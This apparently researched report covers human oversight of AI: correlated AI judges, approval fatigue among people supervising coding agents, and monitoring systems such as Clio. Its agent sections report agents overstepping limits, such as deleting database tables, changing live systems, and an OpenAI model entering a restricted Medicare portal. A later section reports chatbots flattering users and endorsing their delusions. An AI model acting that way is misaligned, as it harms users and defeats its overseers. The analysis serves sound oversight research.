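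### Telling reviewers where to look

Reviewers can use their time better if they know which outputs are risky. In the earlier example, with a 5% error rate and a $1,000 loss, a check was worth $30, so checking every output loses money if each check costs $50. Suppose a signal identifies a risky fifth of the outputs, with an error rate of 20%, and the rest have an error rate of 1.25%. Checking an output from the risky fifth is then worth $120, while checking one of the others is worth $7.50, so the organisation can check only the risky fifth.

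Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this sort in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their earlier trial had shown that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when given bad advice. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

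Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to set their expectations. They also saw a score and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three AI models. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, the light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

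Physicians who received the warning and the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a substantial gain from a change to the screen, though the true effect could be small. Planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the intervention may recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different designs.

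Everyone in the treatment group got both parts, so it is unclear which one worked. Evidence on general warnings makes the case-by-case light the likelier cause, but only a trial with separate groups could confirm that. The overall score combines cases with sound and faulty advice, so readers can't tell from it whether physicians rejected more of the errors, or whether an orange light led some of them to reject good recommendations. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than physicians would meet on an ordinary shift.

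### Using AI to check AI

The coloured light depends on AI models judging another model's work, and many organisations already use AI this way. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, in which 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a warning that clinicians who use AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them".

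An AI can be an effective checker because it doesn't get bored, costs little and can read everything. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, an AI system working through simulated medical cases produced 728 hallucinations, such as invented patient statements and test results. A second model, Meta's Llama 4, blocked 532 of them, or 73%. The junior clinicians' rate was only 15.8%, but the two groups of errors were different and one may have been easier to spot.

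But the checker missed the other 196 hallucinations, which affected 69.6% of the cases. The system had produced an average of 3.4 hallucinations per case, so catching 73% of them still left at least one in most cases. A reviewer who knows only the 73% figure could easily think that most cases are free of hallucinations.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to accept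 the mistakes it would have made itself.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to a second check. Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing and they catch 60%. For cases in between, let φ (phi) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical:

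> share that both miss = 0.16 + 0.24φ

With φ at 0.39, the two checkers together catch about 75% of errors. In the example with a 5% error rate and a $10,000 loss, the second checker is then worth about $73 per output, compared with $120 if it were independent.

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who measured it among nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. A standard formula converts the average correlation into the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

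> effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine models, that is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more similar models can never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

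Agreement between the models was also weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one question.

Kohli included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and a task with clearer answers might give a different correlation. But newer and stronger models do not seem to remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made many of the same errors, even when the researchers used more advanced versions.

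This is a reason for caution about the trial of 72 physicians. The three models that set the coloured light were judging errors that the researchers had planted. In practice they would have to catch ChatGPT's own errors, which they may be more likely to make too. One of the three, GPT-5.1, would be rating its own recommendations. The light might then turn green for the mistakes that matter most. A trial using natural errors would show how much of the 7.6-point gain remains.

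An AI checker is more useful when it works from evidence that the first model lacked or overlooked. A second chatbot can search a database of court decisions to see whether a precedent is listed there, which is more informative than asking it whether the precedent sounds genuine, since its training is similar to the first model's. If a doctor is relying on an AI summary of a patient's record, a second model could search the full record for allergies and show her the page where it found one. She could then catch an allergy that the summary left out and confirm it in seconds. If the search finds nothing, she learns less, because both models may have failed to read the same scanned letter.

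## Can people oversee AI agents that act for them?

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so people can check it first. An AI agent can send emails, delete files or change a database itself, and some of these actions are irreversible. Its supervisor has to spot a dangerous step among a long series of harmless ones and refuse it before it takes effect.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, which was still by far the main use of agents in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A single session can bring hundreds of requests for approval, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes, and nobody can study each one and still get much work done.

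### What the user would need to know

Suppose a programmer at a clinic asks an agent to fix a booking page that shows some appointments an hour late, then put the new version on a test server. The agent asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, which was Claude Code's default for individual subscribers until August 2026.

The agent reads the code without asking, finds the fault and requests permission to edit a file. The programmer can easily judge this request because the screen shows the old and new lines. The clinic's version-control software keeps the old lines, so the programmer can reverse a bad edit.

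Next, the agent asks to run a setup script, and the screen shows only the command `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses this command as an example of a request that looks routine, although approving it allows any code in the script to run. The programmer would have to read the script to find out what that code does.

The agent then asks to run the project's own command for updating the database. She would need to know which database it will change, whether there is a recent backup and what else the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which such a command also deleted three tables. In another test, a deployment tool overwrote part of the program's source code. The user had requested exactly those commands, so comparing the agent's request with the user's instructions would not have revealed the problem.

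Finally, the agent asks to copy the new version to a server, and she has to make sure the address is not for the live server that patients use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that tried to change a live database, and another that misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared server. The same difficulty arises in office work, where someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder may not know which colleagues still need the files.

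The programmer can refuse any of the four requests, but for three of them the screen doesn't show her enough to decide well. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements can create an illusion of human control.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users are badly placed to supervise agents. The user is trying to finish her own work while also judging each step as an expert would, keeping track of the agent's plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. Repeated requests for approval lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Deskilling also leaves the user less able to judge the agent's work. They conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

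They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use user approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident, the developer may count that as a success. The system could then learn to write more summaries like it, which would make users even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, so their argument depends on the research they cite. Some of it is about agents. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Programmers have also described supervising agents as stultifying. Other sources are about older automation, or people who used AI to write essays. Together with the evidence on deskilling, this research makes it plausible that heavy users of agents will lose some of the skill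 they need to oversee them.

The stronger claim, that supervising agents itself makes people worse at supervising them, is an inference. Testing it would mean following the same supervisors for months and comparing them with colleagues who still did the work by hand. The feedback loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues warn of it but do not claim to have observed it in a product.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. Usage data show that people are adapting, but often by letting agents act without asking for approval.

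### How often people approve, interrupt or let agents run

Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 93% according to its account of how it built the feature. By comparison, they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

People could approve 97% of requests and still be reviewing them carefully, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% were safe. The figure for plans shows that the same users do reject some of them, though perhaps only because they want the work done differently.

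Many users switch off the requests for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point either bypassed all permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

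Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study. A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next. The two trends are consistent with people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because someone who approves each step can refuse one and so has less need to interrupt.

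*SWE-chat* (2026) used independent data on Claude Code sessions and found that users interrupted a lower share of turns, between 3.5% and 5.2%, depending on how much of the coding they left to the agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's study. Users corrected the agent after it had finished a turn more often than they interrupted it.

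These figures count clicks, which don't show whether anyone read the request. To measure that, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the screen showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

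Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to promote a feature that replaces human approval. Even so, real users could refuse dangerous commands three times as often as these testers and still approve most of them.

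Human approval would have added very little to the automated check. The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 and still let 110 through.

A firm that counts such approvals as a safeguard may therefore be misjudging its risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy specifies. It proposes judging approval by evidence such as how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject requests, and whether they catch planted errors, which the firm blocks before they can do harm.

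### Five ways to arrange oversight

Approving every action is only one of several designs, and most products combine more than one.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve every action** | Steps that look wrong on the screen | Harm behind a routine command, and much else once people tire | Constant interruption |
| **Approve only risky or irreversible actions** | Deletions, payments and messages, if the system classifies them correctly | Harmful actions classified as safe | Fewer interruptions, but someone must draw the line |
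| **Limit access in advance** | Anything outside the limits, however inattentive the user | Mistakes inside the limits | Time to set up, and some blocked legitimate work |
| **Review afterwards** | Faults visible in the finished work | Harm already done along the way | Reviewers' time, and delay |
| **Stop on demand** | Trouble that someone notices in time | Fast mistakes, and anything that happens unwatched | Someone's attention, and half-finished tasks |

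A system that asks the user only about risky actions needs a way to decide which actions are risky. Claude Code's automatic mode uses an AI model for most of these decisions. The model allows actions it classifies as harmless and blocks the rest. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

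In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up" may mean the files on her own computer or everyone's. Asking her would settle this in seconds, so it is worth interrupting her. Anthropic recommends that people still review actions that affect important live systems.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

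Limits on access work even when nobody is paying attention. If the clinic gives its agent a password only for the test database, the agent can't delete live appointments even if the programmer approves everything. Anthropic describes isolating an agent this way as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability and the isolation breaks when the agent needs outside network access. But limits don't prevent mistakes in work the agent is allowed to do, so an agent with permission to edit the booking page can still introduce a fault there.

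Review afterwards catches some of those faults. Programmers usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague examines before it becomes part of the shared code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March.

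*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub. They approved 27.9% of these requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be sensible.

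Another study of the same collection of pull requests casts doubt on whether agents make reviewers careless. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers whose projects had adopted agents with 228 whose projects had not. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, and developers who worked with agents did slightly more testing. The two studies used different comparisons, so the evidence that scrutiny declined is stronger than the evidence that agents caused the decline.

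Reviewers seem to let through more faults in agents' code than in people's. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed pull requests that had passed review, 6,774 by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. For instance, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The same agent supplied the fix in 69.6% of cases, so the extra faults may make less work for people than the higher odds suggest.

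Reviewing code also doesn't reveal everything an agent did while writing it. A colleague could approve the clinic's corrected booking page without learning that the agent had deleted three tables while correcting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore advises teams to treat code review and the approval of actions as separate checks.

A stop button is essential, but someone has to be watching to use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most of the 30 agents it covers let users stop them, though some lacked fine-grained controls. Agents that operate a web browser gave users little chance to step in midway. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* collected, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. By August 2026, however, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight, when a stop button is little use unless an automatic alarm wakes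 someone.

According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also argues that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. Companies already apply this reasoning to trusted staff. A bank, for example, limits what its cashiers can withdraw and records what they do, without assuming that any of them is dishonest.

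Comparing an AI agent to a cashier is useful because it shifts attention from whether a model seems trustworthy to how much damage it could do. But a cashier usually knows when an instruction is odd, may ask a colleague about it, and can serve only one customer at a time. An agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of records before anyone notices, so it may need tighter limits than an employee.

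### Fewer and better-placed interventions

The failures of constant approval don't show that human oversight is hopeless. They may only show that people do badly when systems ask them about everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its model, each request makes the reviewer a little more likely to approve the next one without thought, so a system that asks more often can end up less safe. This result comes from modelling, not from a study of real reviewers, but some arithmetic shows when it would hold:

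> share of dangerous actions stopped = share sent to the reviewer × share the reviewer refuses

Anthropic's testers saw every request and refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If a filter sent a reviewer far fewer requests but passed on only 80% of the dangerous ones, she would have to refuse more than 17% (0.136 ÷ 0.80) of the dangerous requests she saw to stop a larger share than the testers did. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, when they were fresh. If the filter only kept the reviewer fresh, she would therefore stop about the same share of dangerous actions as testers who saw every request.

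The requests also have to be easier to judge. If the reviewer saw 80% of the dangerous actions and better information led her to refuse half of those, she would stop 40% of all dangerous actions, about three times as many as the testers did. She would never see the other 20%, so the filter is suitable only if access limits or backups can contain the damage from those actions.

*Shall We Approve?* tests one way to provide better information. Its system first runs a command in an isolated copy of the computer, then reports what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes long, or perhaps 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace. An AI model made the decisions in these tests, so they don't show how much the reports would help a person.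 Still, the clinic's programmer could read a report of that length, though not the raw trace, before approving a database update.

The best time to ask users for approval may be before the agent starts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents first confirm the goal and scope of a task, then take low-risk actions without asking, ask before risky ones, and never take certain others. It also recommends restore points, so that users can undo mistakes rather than having to catch them all in advance. Future studies still need to test these proposals, but they fit Anthropic's finding that users seldom reject single commands and often reject plans, which they can judge by what they want done.

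Mitchell and colleagues favour several of the same measures, including clear limits on what an agent may do alone and reviewing related actions as a batch. They doubt that better tools are enough, because a tired or unqualified reviewer can misread even a good report. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people practise the underlying work without AI. They suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

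People at the leading AI companies still steer much of the work that AI does. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, likewise finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

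The 88% figure measures how often people took part, not how often they prevented a mistake. It includes programmers who told an agent to try a different approach, and might include those who added a single line. The figure suggests that agents still depend on human direction for most changes, at least at DeepMind, but it does not show that the same people would notice a dangerous command among hundreds of safe ones. Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to think most would not.

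## What does monitoring of use reveal, and what does it cost?

Someone who supervises one agent or checks one summary cannot see that the same mistake is happening in many other places. Monitoring can reveal such patterns because it gathers evidence from many uses. It usually comes too late to prevent the first error, but it may prevent many later ones.

### What each party can see

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same summary software, which omits allergies that appear only in scanned letters. Over a year, one patient in each hospital has an allergic reaction as a result. Each hospital sees a single bad outcome and may blame a tired doctor. The software's provider could find the same omission in all 50 hospitals' summaries, but it doesn't know that anyone fell ill. A health regulator hears of the reactions only if the hospitals report them, and the reports may not mention AI.

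Providers can see conversations across all their customers but not what happened afterwards. Deployers can see what happened, but only in their own settings. Public authorities depend on what providers and deployers choose or are required to tell them.

Each of these views is also incomplete. Some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from keeping their data, and a provider that has published its model's weights can't see what other people do with their copies. A hospital may not know that a doctor has pasted a patient's notes into a chatbot on her own phone.

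The NIST report on monitoring is the broadest survey of these problems. For it, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operations:** does the service run consistently?
- **Human factors:** how do people interact with the system, and is it clear to them?
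- **Security:** is it open to attack or misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** what does it do to people's wellbeing more widely?

Overreliance falls mainly under human factors, the category in which Rao and colleagues list the most gaps. Practitioners don't know enough about what users intend, how their behaviour changes as they get used to a system, or who they are. A chatbot that gives loose medical answers is more worrying if its users are children. Companies also make little use of *telemetry*, the data that software automatically sends back about how people use it. They can ask users directly, but one participant expected pop-up surveys to reach only "people who are unhappy".

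Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion at the workshops than of the published papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on whom NIST invited and which papers it chose. The report collects expert opinion about what is difficult, and doesn't test whether any method of monitoring works. The experts hadn't settled some basic questions, such as who should do the monitoring, how often, and who should act on what it finds.

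### Logs, overrides and outcomes

The cheapest evidence a deployer has is its own logs. A hospital can count how often doctors reject or correct the AI's summaries, which is called the *override rate*. A low rate looks reassuring, but it has two very different explanations:

> override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs rejected

Suppose doctors on two wards each override 2% of summaries and never reject a correct one. On the first ward, 2% of the summaries contain an error and the doctors catch them all. On the second, 10% contain an error and the doctors catch a fifth of them. The logs show the same override rate for both wards, but on the second, eight of every hundred summaries contain an error that the doctors miss.

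To tell the wards apart, the hospital has to check the summaries that doctors accepted. If a second doctor compared 200 of these with the full records, she would find no errors on the first ward and about 16 on the second. The hospital could also tell the wards apart by planting errors in summaries.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2% over a year, the provider may have improved the software, or the doctors may have developed the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe in people who supervise agents. A high rate may mean that the software is poor or that staff reject good advice by reflex. If telemetry shows that doctors now spend half as long on each summary and seldom open the record behind it, approval fatigue is also a plausible explanation for the fall.

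Following up patients is more direct, because it measures the harm itself. But harm may be discovered late or never, and can be expensive to establish. Serious harm is also rare in any one place. If a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and one in 10,000 usually receives a drug they are allergic to, it can expect two such cases a year. If the new software doubled the risk, it could expect four. But even if the risk hadn't changed, there would be four or more cases in about one year in seven, so a single bad year would prove little. The hospital would learn more by counting near misses, which are more common, or by pooling its figures with those of the other 49 hospitals.

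In field studies, researchers watch people at work and interview them, and can learn things that logs don't record. A researcher on a hospital ward might notice that doctors read only the first paragraph of each summary, or that they trust one colleague to know when the software is wrong. These studies are slow to start. One workshop participant complained of waiting months for permission, even for studies exempt from the full rules on research with human subjects.

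### Summaries of a million conversations

Providers, by contrast, have far more conversations than anyone could read, including many that users would not want a stranger to see. One solution is to have AI models read the conversations instead. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic.

In Clio, a model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out anything that could identify the user. Software groups similar descriptions and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. A second model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details, and a final check removes summaries that still contain some. The analyst sees only the groups, such as people asking for help debugging code.

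In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio put 94% in the right broad category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also find abuse that is invisible in any single conversation. It grouped together a large number of requests, from many different accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

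Anthropic later used Clio to look for harmful reliance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might lead users away from reality or from their own values. Users might come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it decide what they do in personally important matters. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

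About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for false belief. In these, the AI might confirm a user's delusion that relatives and government agencies were following him. Most of the distortion came from the AI agreeing too readily, and much less from invented facts. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

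Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted in a way they regretted. Some users ended relationships or cut themselves off from others because of conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed. Others sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted and immediately regretted it, with complaints such as "It wasn't me."

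The study also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations that ended in regretted actions got a much lower share. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect harm that users haven't noticed, and a company that trained its models only to please users could make the problem worse.

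Distortion also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so someone who followed Claude's advice and regretted it a month later would count as unharmed unless they returned to the same conversation to complain.

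### Why most alarms are false

Rare harms are hard to detect even with a good detector. Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 involve harmful reliance. Its detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful reliance (1,000)** | 900 | 100 |
| **Everything else (9,999,000)** | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

The detector raises about 100,900 flags, and only 900 of them, less than 1%, are right. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours. For half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

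Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do.

The detector is also of little use for tracking trends. If the number of harmful conversations doubled to 2,000, the total number of flags would rise by less than 1%. An increase in the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.01% would produce the same rise, even if nothing else changed.

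The same arithmetic makes the figures for Claude somewhat doubtful. Sharma and colleagues' first model passed 110,233 conversations to a second model, which rated about 1,140 of them, or 0.076% of all the conversations studied, as having severe potential for false belief. If the second model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations it received, those errors would account for nearly all of the 1,140. To check the model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a 1% rate of serious false alarms.

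The screening model also missed relevant conversations. In a test, it discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. This is plausible given how much they could not see, but only if false alarms don't outnumber the missed cases. They warn against reading their results as precise estimates. The descriptions of what goes wrong and the large differences between subjects are more informative than the percentages.

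A detector's alarms are more often correct when it monitors conversations where harm is more common. If 1,000 harmful conversations lay among 100,000 instead of 10 million, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. But Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a provider would find such a group by monitoring people who talk about their health and relationships, the subjects on which they have most reason to want privacy.

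How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only suggests that the user check a claim with someone else, 100,000 false alarms do little damage, but the same number would be intolerable if they led to account closures or police visits.

### The price of being watched

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system hides users' identities. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the rule about small groups and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic needs this access because it can't ban or help people it can't identify. But some users come under suspicion only because they are playing Dungeons & Dragons, and they too lose some of their privacy protection.

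The anonymous summaries may not be completely safe either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and showed that an outsider could recover private medical details from up to 65% of them. An outside team that Anthropic had hired to audit the live system could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they have in mind. They want mathematically guaranteed protection, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to apply to summaries written in ordinary language.

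People may also say less if they know they may be monitored. A man who fears his employer will find out about his drinking might not ask a chatbot about it, and might not ask a doctor either. Tamkin and colleagues concede that a system like Clio could reduce users' trust. Nobody can tell from the recorded conversations how many others never took place.

The best reply to these objections is that a provider can monitor in steps. It can first study conversations in anonymous groups, let a person read individual ones only where there are signs of severe harm, and delete the rest quickly. But deletion makes long-term trends harder to study. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend over a year using conversations that users had rated, which are unrepresentative.

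A hospital that logs how long each doctor spends on a summary can find out whether doctors are really checking, but as their employer it can also use the log to discipline the slowest. That would be unfair and would distort the data. Workshop participants mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Doctors who knew the hospital judged them by their override rate could raise it by rejecting a few harmless summaries. A hospital that wants accurate data would do better to report results by ward and keep them out of individual appraisals, except where someone has been grossly careless.

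AI providers have the most evidence about how their systems are used, but they also have the most to lose from publishing it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that providers face competitive pressure to keep usage data to themselves, even where publishing it would serve the public. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal monitoring of compliance when there are "many compliance failures".

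The study of Claude is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, since two of its four authors work for Anthropic and its results don't flatter the company. The researchers also published their instructions to the models so that other providers can repeat the analysis. But only a company with millions of conversations can do so, and nothing guarantees that it will publish the results. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers run their own studies through Clio. This is an improvement, although the company still controls access to the data.

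### When to tell outsiders

Incident reports could combine what the three parties each know. But Rao and colleagues found that the people who might file them are often unsure what counts as an incident and where to send a report. The public databases each use their own criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Companies have few incentives to report their own failures, apart from legal duties in some cases. Some harms may also involve no single event to report, for example if a chatbot makes a hundred thousand people slightly worse informed about their medicines.

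News of even a serious and obvious incident can take a long time to reach the people affected. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the model opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records.

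The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Emails and texts published in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

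The 84 days between the breach and the notice include both the time OpenAI took to discover what its model had done and the time it then took to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a disclosure deadline would shorten the wait after it. The delay is hard to defend, because the breach had already happened, the agency was easy to identify, and only the agency could check its own systems for damage. OpenAI could have warned the agency without revealing anybody's private conversation.

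Deciding when to report a person for what they might do is much harder. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, five of them pupils, in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that its automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered referring it to the police. They decided that it did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent planning".

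Some OpenAI employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public safety in the spotlight*. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the attack. Solomon responded that "internal review alone is not sufficient" when public safety is at stake.

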